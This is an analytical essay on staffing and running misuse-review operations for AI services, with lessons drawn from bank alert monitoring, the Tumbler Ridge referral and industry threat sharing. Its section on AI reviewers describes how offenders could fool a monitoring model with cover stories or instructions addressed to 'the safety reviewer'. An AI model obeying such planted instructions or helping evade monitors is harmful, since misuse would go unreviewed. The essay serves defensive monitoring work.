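Nearly all of this work is reviewing harmless conversations. If misuse doubled to 200 conversations a day, the company would need only two more reviewers. If a product launch raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.15%, the company would need 104 more reviewers.

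To have 210 reviewers working every day of the week, a service would need to employ about 294, each working five days. If they spend six of their eight hours on alerts, and the rest on training, meetings and breaks, it would need about 390, not counting cover for holidays or illness.

Cutting the false positive rate is by far the easiest way to shrink the team, but a company that raises the threshold to do it will lose some true alerts. If recall fell from 95% to 80%, the monitor would miss another 15 harmful conversations a day. That might be acceptable if the conversations were about clumsy scam emails, but it would be hard to defend if they were about weapons.

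Now suppose the company hires 150 reviewers instead of 210. They can finish 7,200 alerts a day, so about 2,900 are left over. If the company keeps the leftovers, a new alert will wait about 12 days after a month of this. It could ask reviewers to work faster, at about seven minutes per alert, or it could discard what they can't reach. In that case,

overall recall = detector's recall × share of alerts reviewed × reviewers' recall

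If the monitor flags 95% of real cases, reviewers check a random 71% of alerts, and they recognise 90% of the real cases they see, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.71 × 0.90, or about 61%.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in how well people respond to alerts after receiving too many. The term covers several problems with different remedies. Overload means people have more alerts than they can examine properly. Habituation means repeated false alarms have taught them to expect another. People also tend to miss rare targets, even with plenty of time, because they have nearly always been right to conclude that nothing was there.

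Hiring more reviewers relieves overload but doesn't change the share of alerts that are real. In the example, that share is about one in 106, whether the team has 210 members or 400.

In the classic experiment on rare targets, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The two queues in the table above contain 8.7% and 0.9% real cases, close to the rates in the last two conditions. A lower false positive rate may therefore improve reviewers' accuracy as well as reduce the number of reviewers needed.

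Experts have the same difficulty. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare among the cases the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%.

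Evidence on overload and habituation comes from the reminders that medical software shows to clinicians. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same appointment. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. But acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, so time alone didn't seem to make clinicians less responsive. The study was observational, and clinicians with more complicated patients may have had good reasons to ignore more reminders.

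Reading a flagged conversation differs from looking for a tool in a picture or a tumour in a scan because the reviewer usually knows why the detector flagged the conversation, which should help. The exact percentages may not carry over, but people who find nothing in 99 cases out of 100 are probably less alert than people who find something in half of them.

A company can make harmful cases less rare by mixing known ones into the review queue. Adding 500 a day to the example would raise the share of harmful cases from 0.9% to 5.6% and require about ten more reviewers. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people keep finding targets after the targets became rare again. The company could also use the inserted cases to measure its reviewers' recall directly.

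Ancker and colleagues' results suggest merging repeated alerts about the same account into one case. But the merged case has to stay open to new evidence, and one bank failed badly at this.

### How many bank alerts lead to a report

Good figures on the yield of bank alerts are scarce. The best-known come from *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks. Nineteen banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about one report for every 25 alerts. The true yield of the alerts was probably lower, because some reports start with a branch employee's suspicion rather than a software alert. Among banks that tracked follow-up from law enforcement, a median of 4% of SARs led to any. These figures are old, and the institute used them to argue for rule changes.

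When U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, searched its old transactions for cases it should have caught, the search produced 24,179 alerts and 2,121 SARs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018). That is about 9 SARs for every 100 alerts. This rate is probably higher than in ordinary monitoring, because the search concentrated on known weak spots.

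Higher figures for false alerts, such as 95% or 99%, are often quoted. Many come from companies that sell software to reduce false alerts, and these companies seldom define an alert or describe the banks in the sample. Even a sound figure can mislead, because a SAR records a suspicion and a bank can improve its apparent precision by reporting more readily.

As with a lowered threshold, judging whether a bank has enough investigators requires the yield of the next alert, the one just below the point where they stop reviewing. The average yield isn't enough to tell.

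### U.S. Bank's caps

U.S. Bank measured exactly that number for five years. It then stopped measuring it.

The bank used two automated tools: Security Blanket, which scored how unusual each transaction was for the customer, and a set of 22 scenarios. On the software vendor's advice, the bank set Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts each month instead of every alert above a chosen level of risk. That number fell from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. The bank also capped the six scenarios that produced the most alerts.

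Under a threshold of 80, an account that scores 85 always raises an alert, but under a cap of 500 alerts, it raises one only if fewer than 500 other accounts score higher. If crime increases, the number of alerts under the cap stays the same, so the bank misses more crime and managers see no change in the monthly total.

The bank kept the caps because of staffing. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) says that it had 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period. In 2012, with more than $340 billion in assets, it had 30 (32 according to the Justice Department). Competitors paid more and hired its investigators away. An employee's notes said that the number of scenario alerts the bank worked depended increasingly on staffing levels alone, and called this "a risk item". In December 2009 the head of the anti-money-laundering programme, who expected alerts to rise by 47% and requests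 from law enforcement by 123%, told the chief compliance officer that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin". The bank still didn't substantially increase its staff, apart from investigators who arrived when it bought other banks.

From 2007 the bank had investigators review samples of the cases just below the caps, which it otherwise ignored. In November 2011 the staff calculated that, over the previous year, an average of 50% of the transactions in these samples had led to a SAR. The Justice Department gives a range of 30% to 80%. Even 30% is several times the 4% of alerts that led to a SAR at other banks, according to the Bank Policy Institute's survey.

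Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank ended the tests instead. FinCEN concludes that it did so because the tests showed a continuing problem that the bank was not addressing.

Another rule suppressed still more alerts. Once a scenario had flagged an account, no scenario could flag it again for 90 days, however suspicious its activity became and even if the first alert had led to a SAR. The rule presumably saved investigators from reading about the same customer every week, but it meant that a customer who had just been reported could get less scrutiny than other customers until the 90 days ended. A review of three scenarios in 2013 estimated that the rule had suppressed 6,888 "productive" alerts (the Justice Department says "as many as 6,000"). To avoid this danger when merging repeated alerts, an AI company could attach new alerts to an open case and return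 the case to the queue whenever its score rises or a different detector flags the account.

The bank did not always review the alerts that got through. In June 2013, the system flagged more than 57,000 customers for their wire transfers, possibly counting some twice, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

The extra alerts from the scenarios were more likely to lead to a report than those from Security Blanket. A consultant estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more SARs if it had kept the Security Blanket limit at 1,000 alerts a month from April 2006 to December 2008, instead of cutting it to 500. Investigators would have had up to 16,500 more alerts to review over those 33 months, and about 3.4% would have led to a SAR. Half of the scenario cases just below the caps led to a report. With a fixed number of investigators, the bank should probably have moved some of them from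 Security Blanket to the scenarios, and its own test results would have justified the change.

The staff responsible knew that regulators would object, because the OCC had warned the bank several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its team. In 2013 employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that described the caps as a possible cause of missed reports, but the chief compliance officer removed the references to the caps. The same year, the officer in charge of the programme described it as an effort to use "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC. The bank started to fix the problem in June 2014, after questions from the OCC led the bank's chief risk officer to bring in outside lawyers.

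According to the look-back, 1,528 of the late reports, covering more than $318 million, resulted from suppressed alerts. The look-back examined only certain six-month periods, so the real total was higher. In February 2018 the OCC fined the bank $75 million, and its parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million to avoid prosecution. FinCEN set a $185 million penalty but required only $70 million of it on top of the forfeiture. By comparison, 100 more investigators at $150,000 a year each would have cost $75 million over five years.

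FinCEN later also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate. A personal fine matters here because the executives who approve staffing see savings from a small team every year, while a penalty against the bank may come after they have left and fall on the shareholders.

AI companies can cap alerts without meaning to. A review tool that shows each team only the 500 highest-scoring accounts has the same effect as Security Blanket's limit, and so does a rule that closes alerts nobody has opened within a week. If a company has to ration reviews, it should count the alerts it drops and regularly read a sample of them. If many alerts in the sample turn out to be real misuse, that is a reason to hire more reviewers, so the results should go to someone who can approve the money.

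### Letting AI review the alerts

Another AI model could screen the alerts first, instead of 210 reviewers reading them all. If the model reads all 10,095 alerts, dismisses 90% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the real ones, people receive about 1,090 alerts, which 23 reviewers can handle. The monitor's recall falls from 95% to about 90%. This reduces staff as much as a tenfold cut in the false positive rate would, without changing the detector.

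The monitor that Brown and colleagues built gives some support for this, since a language model made its final decisions. But models can refuse cases, as GPT-5.5 did with 7.9% of those in the SafePyramid test. If a model refused the same share of 10,095 daily alerts, people would have to read about 800 more a day, which would take another 17 reviewers.

The sum above also assumes that the reviewing model makes the same proportion of mistakes on every kind of case, but it may make more mistakes on the cases that the detector also gets wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to share more errors, but the more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different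 developers. The study used benchmark questions and job applications, not misuse alerts, so the overlap could be quite different for a monitor. Still, buying the reviewing model from a second company is not enough to make its mistakes independent of the detector's.

Cover stories are a likely shared weakness. The extortionist who used Claude Code claimed to be carrying out authorised security tests. Suppose 30 of the day's 95 true alerts involve a claim like this, and the reviewing model dismisses 18 of them because of it. If it passes on the remaining 12 and 98% of the other 65 true alerts, it passes on about 76 of the 95, or 80%. A company that had tested the model only on cases without a cover story would have expected 98%.

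The offender also writes much of the text that the reviewing model reads, and could include instructions addressed to "the safety reviewer". The model might follow them, whereas a person would probably become more suspicious.

The model's dismissals are hard to check by random sampling because so few of them are mistakes. In the example, the model dismisses about 9,005 alerts a day, and fewer than five of those are real. A random sample of 500 would contain a real case only about one day in four. The company will learn more by sending known cases through the reviewing model, including cases with cover stories, and by having people read the dismissals the model was least certain about.

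A more cautious option is for the model to prepare cases and for people to decide them. The model could collect the account's earlier conversations, mark the relevant passages and list the reasons for and against suspicion. If this cut the time per alert from ten minutes to four, the company would need 84 reviewers instead of 210. Because reviewers would depend on what the model selects, they should be able to open the full conversation and should do so for a random share of cases. Given present error rates, it seems reasonable to let a model close alerts about minor fraud by itself while people read every alert about weapons or planned violence.

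### Expertise, wellbeing and authority

Reviewers are not interchangeable, although the calculations so far assume they are. Someone who can recognise a romance scam may be unable to tell a dangerous experiment from a routine one. If a company has five people who can judge biology alerts, and each can review 48 a day, it can review only 240 biology alerts a day, however many fraud reviewers it hires. The company should therefore plan staffing separately for each harm category and reserve specialists for cases that general reviewers escalate.

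OpenAI has a review structure of this kind for violence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read each flagged conversation with the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss it, act on a breach of policy or escalate it. Fewer cases go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.

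Reviewing can also harm reviewers. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US content moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress and other conditions. A misuse monitor sends the worst material from millions of conversations to a small group of reviewers. Rotating people between harm categories, limiting the hours anyone spends on violent or sexual material, and blurring images by default are sensible precautions, but they all take time that a staffing plan has to include. Experienced reviewers who leave take their knowledge of recent methods with them, as U.S. Bank's investigators presumably did.

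Skilled reviewers also need authority. In its penalty against U.S. Bank, FinCEN stated that appointing a compliance officer doesn't satisfy the law if that officer lacks the authority, resources or time to do the job. In December 2012, a new officer emailed the bank's chief compliance officer about unmonitored money transfers. The chief compliance officer dismissed his concerns and reprimanded him for putting them in writing. Branch employees had been filling in referral forms about such transfers for years, but the anti-money-laundering department didn't investigate the forms until June 2013.

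### The Tumbler Ridge referral

Who has the final say became an urgent question for AI companies in 2026. On 10 February, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot and killed eight people, including five children at her former school, and then killed herself. Eleven days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

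Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account and human reviewers considered whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account, but did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for referral. The attacker later used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

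So the detector worked, and people read the alert. If there was a failure, it was in deciding what to do next. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect's ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn't Alert Police*.

Accounts of that debate conflict. Families of victims have sued OpenAI, and British Columbia sued on 21 September. The families allege that investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team, Chris Lehane, was involved in the original decision (Claims Journal, 2026). No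 court has tested the claims. No court has ever applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company (Sharma, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026).

In April, Claims Journal reported another allegation, that OpenAI wanted to avoid having to contact the police every time its safety team found such a user. If so, the company limited its referrals for much the same reason that U.S. Bank capped its alerts. But the reviewers may simply have applied the written threshold and found that the case did not meet it.

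Whichever account is right, a company can reduce both risks by giving the decision to a named person in the safety team, keeping public relations staff out of it, and recording the reasons whenever someone overrules a recommendation to refer.

### Where to set the threshold for telling the police

Let *p* be the probability that a user will carry out an attack, *B* the harm that a referral would prevent if the threat is real, and *C* the harm that it would do if the user is innocent. Referring the user does more good than harm when

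*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If *B* is 999 times as large as *C*, the company should refer anyone with more than a 0.1% chance of attacking. But *B* has to allow for the chance that the police can't prevent the attack. If they could stop only one attack in ten, the threshold would rise to about 1%.

Attackers are extremely rare even among people who write alarming things, so even thresholds as low as these can be above the average risk. Suppose 20,000 users a year describe violence in worrying detail and ten of them go on to attack someone. The average probability of an attack is then 0.05%, below both thresholds. Referring all 20,000 to the police would mean reporting 1,999 harmless people for each attacker and, at three hours per referral, would occupy about 30 officers full-time. Reviewers have to find the details that put a particular user well above the average,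 such as access to a gun, a named target or returning repeatedly to the same plan.

OpenAI's old threshold required planning to be imminent as well as credible. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so even an accurate prediction in June 2025 might not have met the threshold. Imminence is a more reasonable condition for breaking into someone's house than for passing on information, because once the company bans an account, it can no longer see whether the user is getting closer to acting. If it bans the user without making a referral, nobody may be watching a person it considered too dangerous to keep as a customer.

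OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it now. She wrote only that these changes took place over "the past several months", so some may have come before the shooting. A company that loosens its referral criteria should therefore apply the new ones to accounts it banned under the old ones, which takes little work. We can't know whether this would have prevented the attack, since the police might not have been able to act on the information.

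### Reporting too much

After a case like Tumbler Ridge, a company has strong reasons to refer almost everyone. Victims' families may sue over a missed referral, while most unnecessary referrals go unnoticed. Banks have long faced similar incentives, which lead to defensive reporting, where they file SARs to protect themselves whether or not the reports are likely to help anyone. Takáts (2011) modelled this mathematically in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. If the fines for failing to report are too high, banks report so many transactions that the authorities can no longer pick out the important ones. Takáts suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

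OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. We therefore can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including particular figures. The most useful would be the share of referrals that the police considered worth pursuing, and the number of people they contacted who turned out to be harmless.

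The volume is small compared with OpenAI's reports of child sexual abuse material and child endangerment. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, although several reports can concern one user or one item. Much of the difference comes from what reviewers have to establish. Possessing an abuse image is itself a crime, and software can recognise known images, whereas reviewers who refer someone for planned violence have to predict what that person will do.

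Mistaken predictions can harm the people concerned. In Brazil, information that OpenAI supplied through the FBI led to the arrest of a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. He may have been dangerous, and his arrest may have saved a child's life. But if the lawyer is right about the messages, investigators had to judge the conversation from his half alone. Companies should send both sides, because a remark can mean something very different when it answers a question from the model.

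Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police in August 2026 over apparent threats to its chief executive. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him, according to *The chatbot murder guide* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera). In the same article, Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, warns that a low threshold could flag novelists working out a murder plot. Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer, says forcing companies to build a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far", though she finds the concern about mass killings hard to dismiss.

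Companies also have options between a ban and a call to the police. ChatGPT will be able to end conversations with people who seem fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause accounts after several such conversations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A pause gives a specialist time to read the account's history before the user is likely to move elsewhere. But pauses add another queue of cases to review, and if there are too few reviewers, a pause will expire before anyone reads the case.

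## How do institutions warn one another about new methods?

A company that bans an offender protects only its own service. As de Mello Barreto points out, the offender can move to another company's model, or use several models at once so that no single company sees enough to be suspicious. Criminals do the same with banks, and banks have built several channels for warning one another.

The warnings carry three kinds of information. The first is a typology, which is a written description of how a particular crime works and what signs it leaves. The second is a technical indicator, which is a trace that software can search for, such as a web address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. The third is the name of a customer.

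| Information | Bank example | AI example | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typology | Employers pay couriers and builders with criminal cash | Extortionists keep a cover story in an agent's instruction file | Build a scenario or detector and test it |
| Technical indicator | A cryptocurrency address that received a ransom | The text of a new jailbreak | Search for it the same day |
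| Named customer | A trading company that issues false invoices | The email address and payment card of a banned user | Review that customer's account at once |

A recipient can act faster on a name than on a typology, but sending a name carries more legal risk. Publishing a typology accuses nobody, so anyone can do it. An indicator may identify a person, as an internet address sometimes does. A sender who names a customer is accusing someone who usually doesn't know about the warning and can't answer it. Typologies stay useful for longer than names, because an offender can get a new email address in minutes but a new method takes work to invent. A good typology also helps to catch offenders nobody has heard of yet.

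Even a slow exchange of warnings can save time. If each of six companies has a 20% chance of noticing a new method in a given week, a company on its own would need five weeks on average to notice it. The chance that at least one of the six notices it in a week is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, so a group that shared everything would need about a week and a half. The real saving would be smaller, because companies with similar detectors tend to miss the same things.

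### From first victims to a working scenario

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes the broadest typologies. It collects cases from its member countries and describes the methods the cases share, often with a list of warning signs. It has long covered trade-based laundering, in which criminals move money by charging too much or too little for real or fictitious goods.

FinCEN's advisories and alerts are narrower and easier to use. Each describes a method, lists warning signs and usually gives a key term. A bank that sees the signs writes the key term in its SAR, so analysts can find every report on the subject with one search. FinCEN can then use the reports to improve its next advisory. But a new key term produces a jump in labelled reports whether or not the crime has become more common, so the increase can be misleading.

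Central collection matters because a single institution can't see some methods on its own. FIU-the Netherlands, the Dutch agency that receives such reports, describes an example in its *Annual review 2023* (2024). Its analysts combined reports from about a hundred institutions in ten sectors and found a group of financial intermediaries who made payments for other people in various industries. The pattern pointed to large-scale international trade-based laundering. The transactions spanned several years, so the method had been in use long before anyone combined the reports.

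The delay can be estimated for one typology, the scam known as pig butchering. The scammer befriends or courts a victim online, sometimes for months, then persuades the victim to put savings into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The scam began earlier in Asia, so the table starts from the first wave of American complaints that the FBI counted.

| Date | Step | Months since January 2021 |
|---|---|---:|
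| January–July 2021 | The FBI receives more than 1,800 complaints about online romance scams | 0 |
| September 2021 | The FBI warns the public that these scammers are turning to fake cryptocurrency investments | 8 |
| September 2023 | FinCEN issues an alert with warning signs and the key term "FIN-2023-PIGBUTCHERING" | 32 |
| March 2024 | A quick bank starts running a suitable scenario (assuming six months' work) | 38 |
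| January 2026 | A slow bank does so (assuming 28 months) | 60 |

The last two rows are estimates. The slow bank takes as long as TD Bank took to introduce its scenario for frequent small payments after staff requested one. On these assumptions, a working scenario arrives three to five years after the first complaints. In both cases, most of the first three years pass before FinCEN issues its alert.

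The bank's own part takes months because it has to turn each warning sign into a rule. One sign in FinCEN's alert is a customer who cashes in savings early, or borrows against a home, and then tries to send the money to a cryptocurrency business. To write a rule for this, the bank has to connect its savings and mortgage records to its payment records, keep a list of cryptocurrency businesses, and choose an amount and a period. It then has to run the rule on old transactions to see how many alerts the rule would raise. A bank could have begun this work two years earlier from the FBI's warning, though that warning was less detailed.

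An AI company can act on a warning much faster, since it can add a rule or rewrite a policy within hours, but the warning may still arrive late. Anthropic's September 2026 report covered cases going back to December 2025, so other companies may have learned of some of them up to nine months after they happened.

### Asking another bank about a customer

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the security law that Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, lets American financial institutions share information about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. Suppose a small import company at bank A keeps receiving round sums from an account at bank B. An exchange would go like this:

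1. Both banks register with FinCEN, name a contact person and renew the registration every year.
2. Bank A checks that bank B is registered, and asks what it knows about the account.
3. Bank B decides whether to answer. The scheme is voluntary, so it can decline.
4. Both banks keep the information secure. They may use it to detect and report suspicious activity, to decide whether to keep an account or carry out a transaction, and to meet related legal duties.

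If the banks follow these rules, the law protects them from civil lawsuits over the exchange. Neither bank may reveal whether it has filed a SAR, so bank B can describe the payments that worried it but can't say that it reported them. Banks don't have to tell FinCEN about each exchange, so it's hard to count the exchanges or find out what they achieved.

Singapore has built a central platform, COSMIC, where banks share information about customers, and has published results from it. COSMIC opened on 1 April 2024 with six large commercial banks. It covers three risks: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. A bank can ask another participant about a customer, volunteer information, or put the customer on a watchlist, but only if the customer has shown certain warning signs. A watchlist entry requires stronger signs than a question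 does.

In the platform's first year, participating banks filed an additional 461 suspicious transaction reports covering S$1.6 billion (US$1.2 billion), according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026). They also closed 1,152 suspicious accounts and monitored another 91 customers more closely whose behaviour didn't yet justify a report. Sun (2026) reported in the Straits Times article *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* that the platform helped uncover two suspicious networks.

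The reports covered about S$3.5 million each on average, so the banks were not using COSMIC for trivial cases. But these figures only count what banks did, so we can't tell from them how many of the customers were criminals, how many of the closed accounts belonged to honest businesses, or how many of the cases a bank would have found alone. FATF recommended expanding the platform. Fintech News Singapore reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, plans to add banks and cover more risks within two years, while trying to keep banks from dropping customers without good reason.

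A separate Singapore trial may give better evidence. MAS, the police, the government's technology agency and five banks are testing whether AI models detect scam payments better when trained on data from several banks and public bodies (Chia, 2026, *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026*). MAS expects findings in 2027 and will use them to help decide whether the industry should have a permanent shared system.

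### The Dutch attempt to monitor payments together

In July 2020, five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to search their payments together for patterns that none of them could see alone. The five handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*.

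TMNL began with business customers and replaced identifying details with codes. Each bank would contribute its data, a joint model would search the combined payments, and the banks would investigate the alerts. Such a model can follow money that launderers move through several banks.

ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* reported that the venture had the support of the Dutch financial intelligence unit, the fiscal investigators, the central bank and two ministries. But Dutch rules didn't permit joint monitoring, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan*, and the government's bill fell short of the venture's full plan because it would have let banks outsource only the generation of alerts to a shared body. The Dutch data protection authority warned that the bill opened the door to unprecedented mass surveillance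 by banks.

The European Union agreed a new anti-money-laundering regulation, and in July 2024 the Dutch banks decided that the model of TMNL, their anti-money-laundering coalition, was incompatible with it. They began to wind TMNL down, although the regulation doesn't apply until 10 July 2027 (O'Donoghue (2024), *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). The Dutch financial intelligence unit called the decision "premature" and drew attention to criminals who supply cash for wages in healthcare, parcel delivery and construction (O'Donoghue (2024), *Dutch FIU laments 'premature' wind down of TMNL*). Such schemes pass through many small employers and their subcontractors, so a single bank is likely to see only part of one.

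The unit had a point about timing, since the banks gave up a working system three years before the new rules took effect. But they would have spent those years on something they expected to have to close. Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) argues that the new EU rules may even leave more room for other kinds of partnership. AI companies considering a joint monitor can learn from the order of events. TMNL proved the technology was feasible, built the organisation and only then learned that it wouldn't get the legal permission it needed. Singapore passed a law first and opened COSMIC the day it came into force.

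### The channels between AI companies

The main private channel runs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out what it covers:

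- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and other ways around the safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, with information about who is responsible
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, including improving their monitors. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had shared collections of jailbreaks by February 2026, and the Forum had used the agreement to develop test datasets for prompts that could serve either honest or harmful research in biology and cybersecurity.

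Jailbreaks are a sensible thing to share first because they contain little or no personal data and a recipient can add them to a detector's training data immediately. Piet and colleagues found that new jailbreaks draw heavily on old ones, so a shared example may also help catch later variations.

The Forum reports that the sharing led to concrete improvements but gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvements were. Members could measure the benefit quite easily. Before retraining its detector, each could run the newly shared jailbreaks through it and count how many got past. If almost none did, the exchange would be adding little.

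The agreement is also deliberately narrow in scope. The Forum argues that this brings together the teams who work on a problem and spares them information they can't use. But a romance scammer who uses a chatbot without a jailbreak doesn't seem to fit any of the three categories, and neither do most cases of surveillance or planned violence. The agreement doesn't cover developers outside the Forum either, although the Forum intends to run a trial with other frontier AI companies.

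Anyone can read public threat reports, including a small company that could never join the Forum and a bank that wants to know how scammers use chatbots. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven from OpenAI between February 2024 and June 2025, or roughly one every three months. But the companies choose which cases to include, and a report written for the public may leave out the details an engineer would need to build a detector.

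Companies also refer some users to governments, but a referral usually doesn't warn the rest of the industry. If OpenAI had referred the Tumbler Ridge attacker in 2025, the information would have gone to the police but probably not to other AI companies. Warnings about methods can reach other companies too. Anthropic says it regularly shares technical indicators, attackers' methods and investigation findings with partners in government and industry.

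### A common language for attacks

A warning is less useful if the recipient has to guess what the sender means. One company may call an attack "account takeover" while another calls it "credential abuse", so their counts can't be compared. Cybersecurity specialists reduce this problem with ATT&CK, a database of attack methods maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It describes attacks by tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, the ways of achieving them. Each technique has its own ID, such as T1566 for phishing.

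Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) applied this language to the 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that they summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

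Most of the users wanted help with preparation. Some 560 users (67.3%) used Claude to write malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving through a network after breaking into one part of it. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all users.

The score is Anthropic's own and adds the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Suppose somebody with no clear bad intent produces a program that can spread by itself, and we rate intent at 0, the model's contribution at 0.9 and possible impact at 0.6. Multiplying gives 0, while adding with equal weights gives 1.5 out of 3, or 50 out of 100. Adding is better for deciding what deserves a closer look, but the result isn't the probability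 of a successful attack.

Ranking attackers by the variety of their methods can miss dangerous ones. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used 30, similar to many medium-risk accounts, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. It was dangerous because it had built software around Claude Code that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack and choose each next step itself, and ATT&CK has no technique number for this kind of automation.

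All 13,873 observations fitted an existing category, so there were no unclassified cases to reveal the gap. A company that received only the technique numbers would have mistaken the espionage group for an ordinary attacker. Shared categories therefore need free-text descriptions, and someone has to read those descriptions. Anthropic is discussing additions to ATT&CK with MITRE and developing detection signals for behaviour that the database doesn't yet cover.

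The mapping is weaker evidence about trends. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic's summary presents this as a sign that attackers are becoming more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, and they report that the most common techniques changed little during the year. They also included only accounts with enough detail to map, and the score depends partly on Anthropic's own classifiers. The rise may well be real, but no one can tell how much of it came from changes at Anthropic until another company maps its banned accounts in the same way.

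### Why companies hold back

Communications law is a serious obstacle to sharing what users write. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies from disclosing their users' messages. De Mello Barreto lists the exceptions, which include consent, protecting the company's own rights and property, and emergencies involving immediate danger of death or serious injury. The emergency exception allows disclosure to the authorities, so it wouldn't cover a warning to a competitor. European law adds limits on handling data about suspected crimes.

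Companies can avoid most of this by leaving users out of the warning, since a jailbreak works the same way whoever types it. Disguising users' identities is less reliable. A company could convert each banned user's phone number into a scrambled code and share only the codes. But there are only about ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so an ordinary computer can scramble all of them and look for matches. TMNL also used codes in place of names, and this didn't satisfy its critics.

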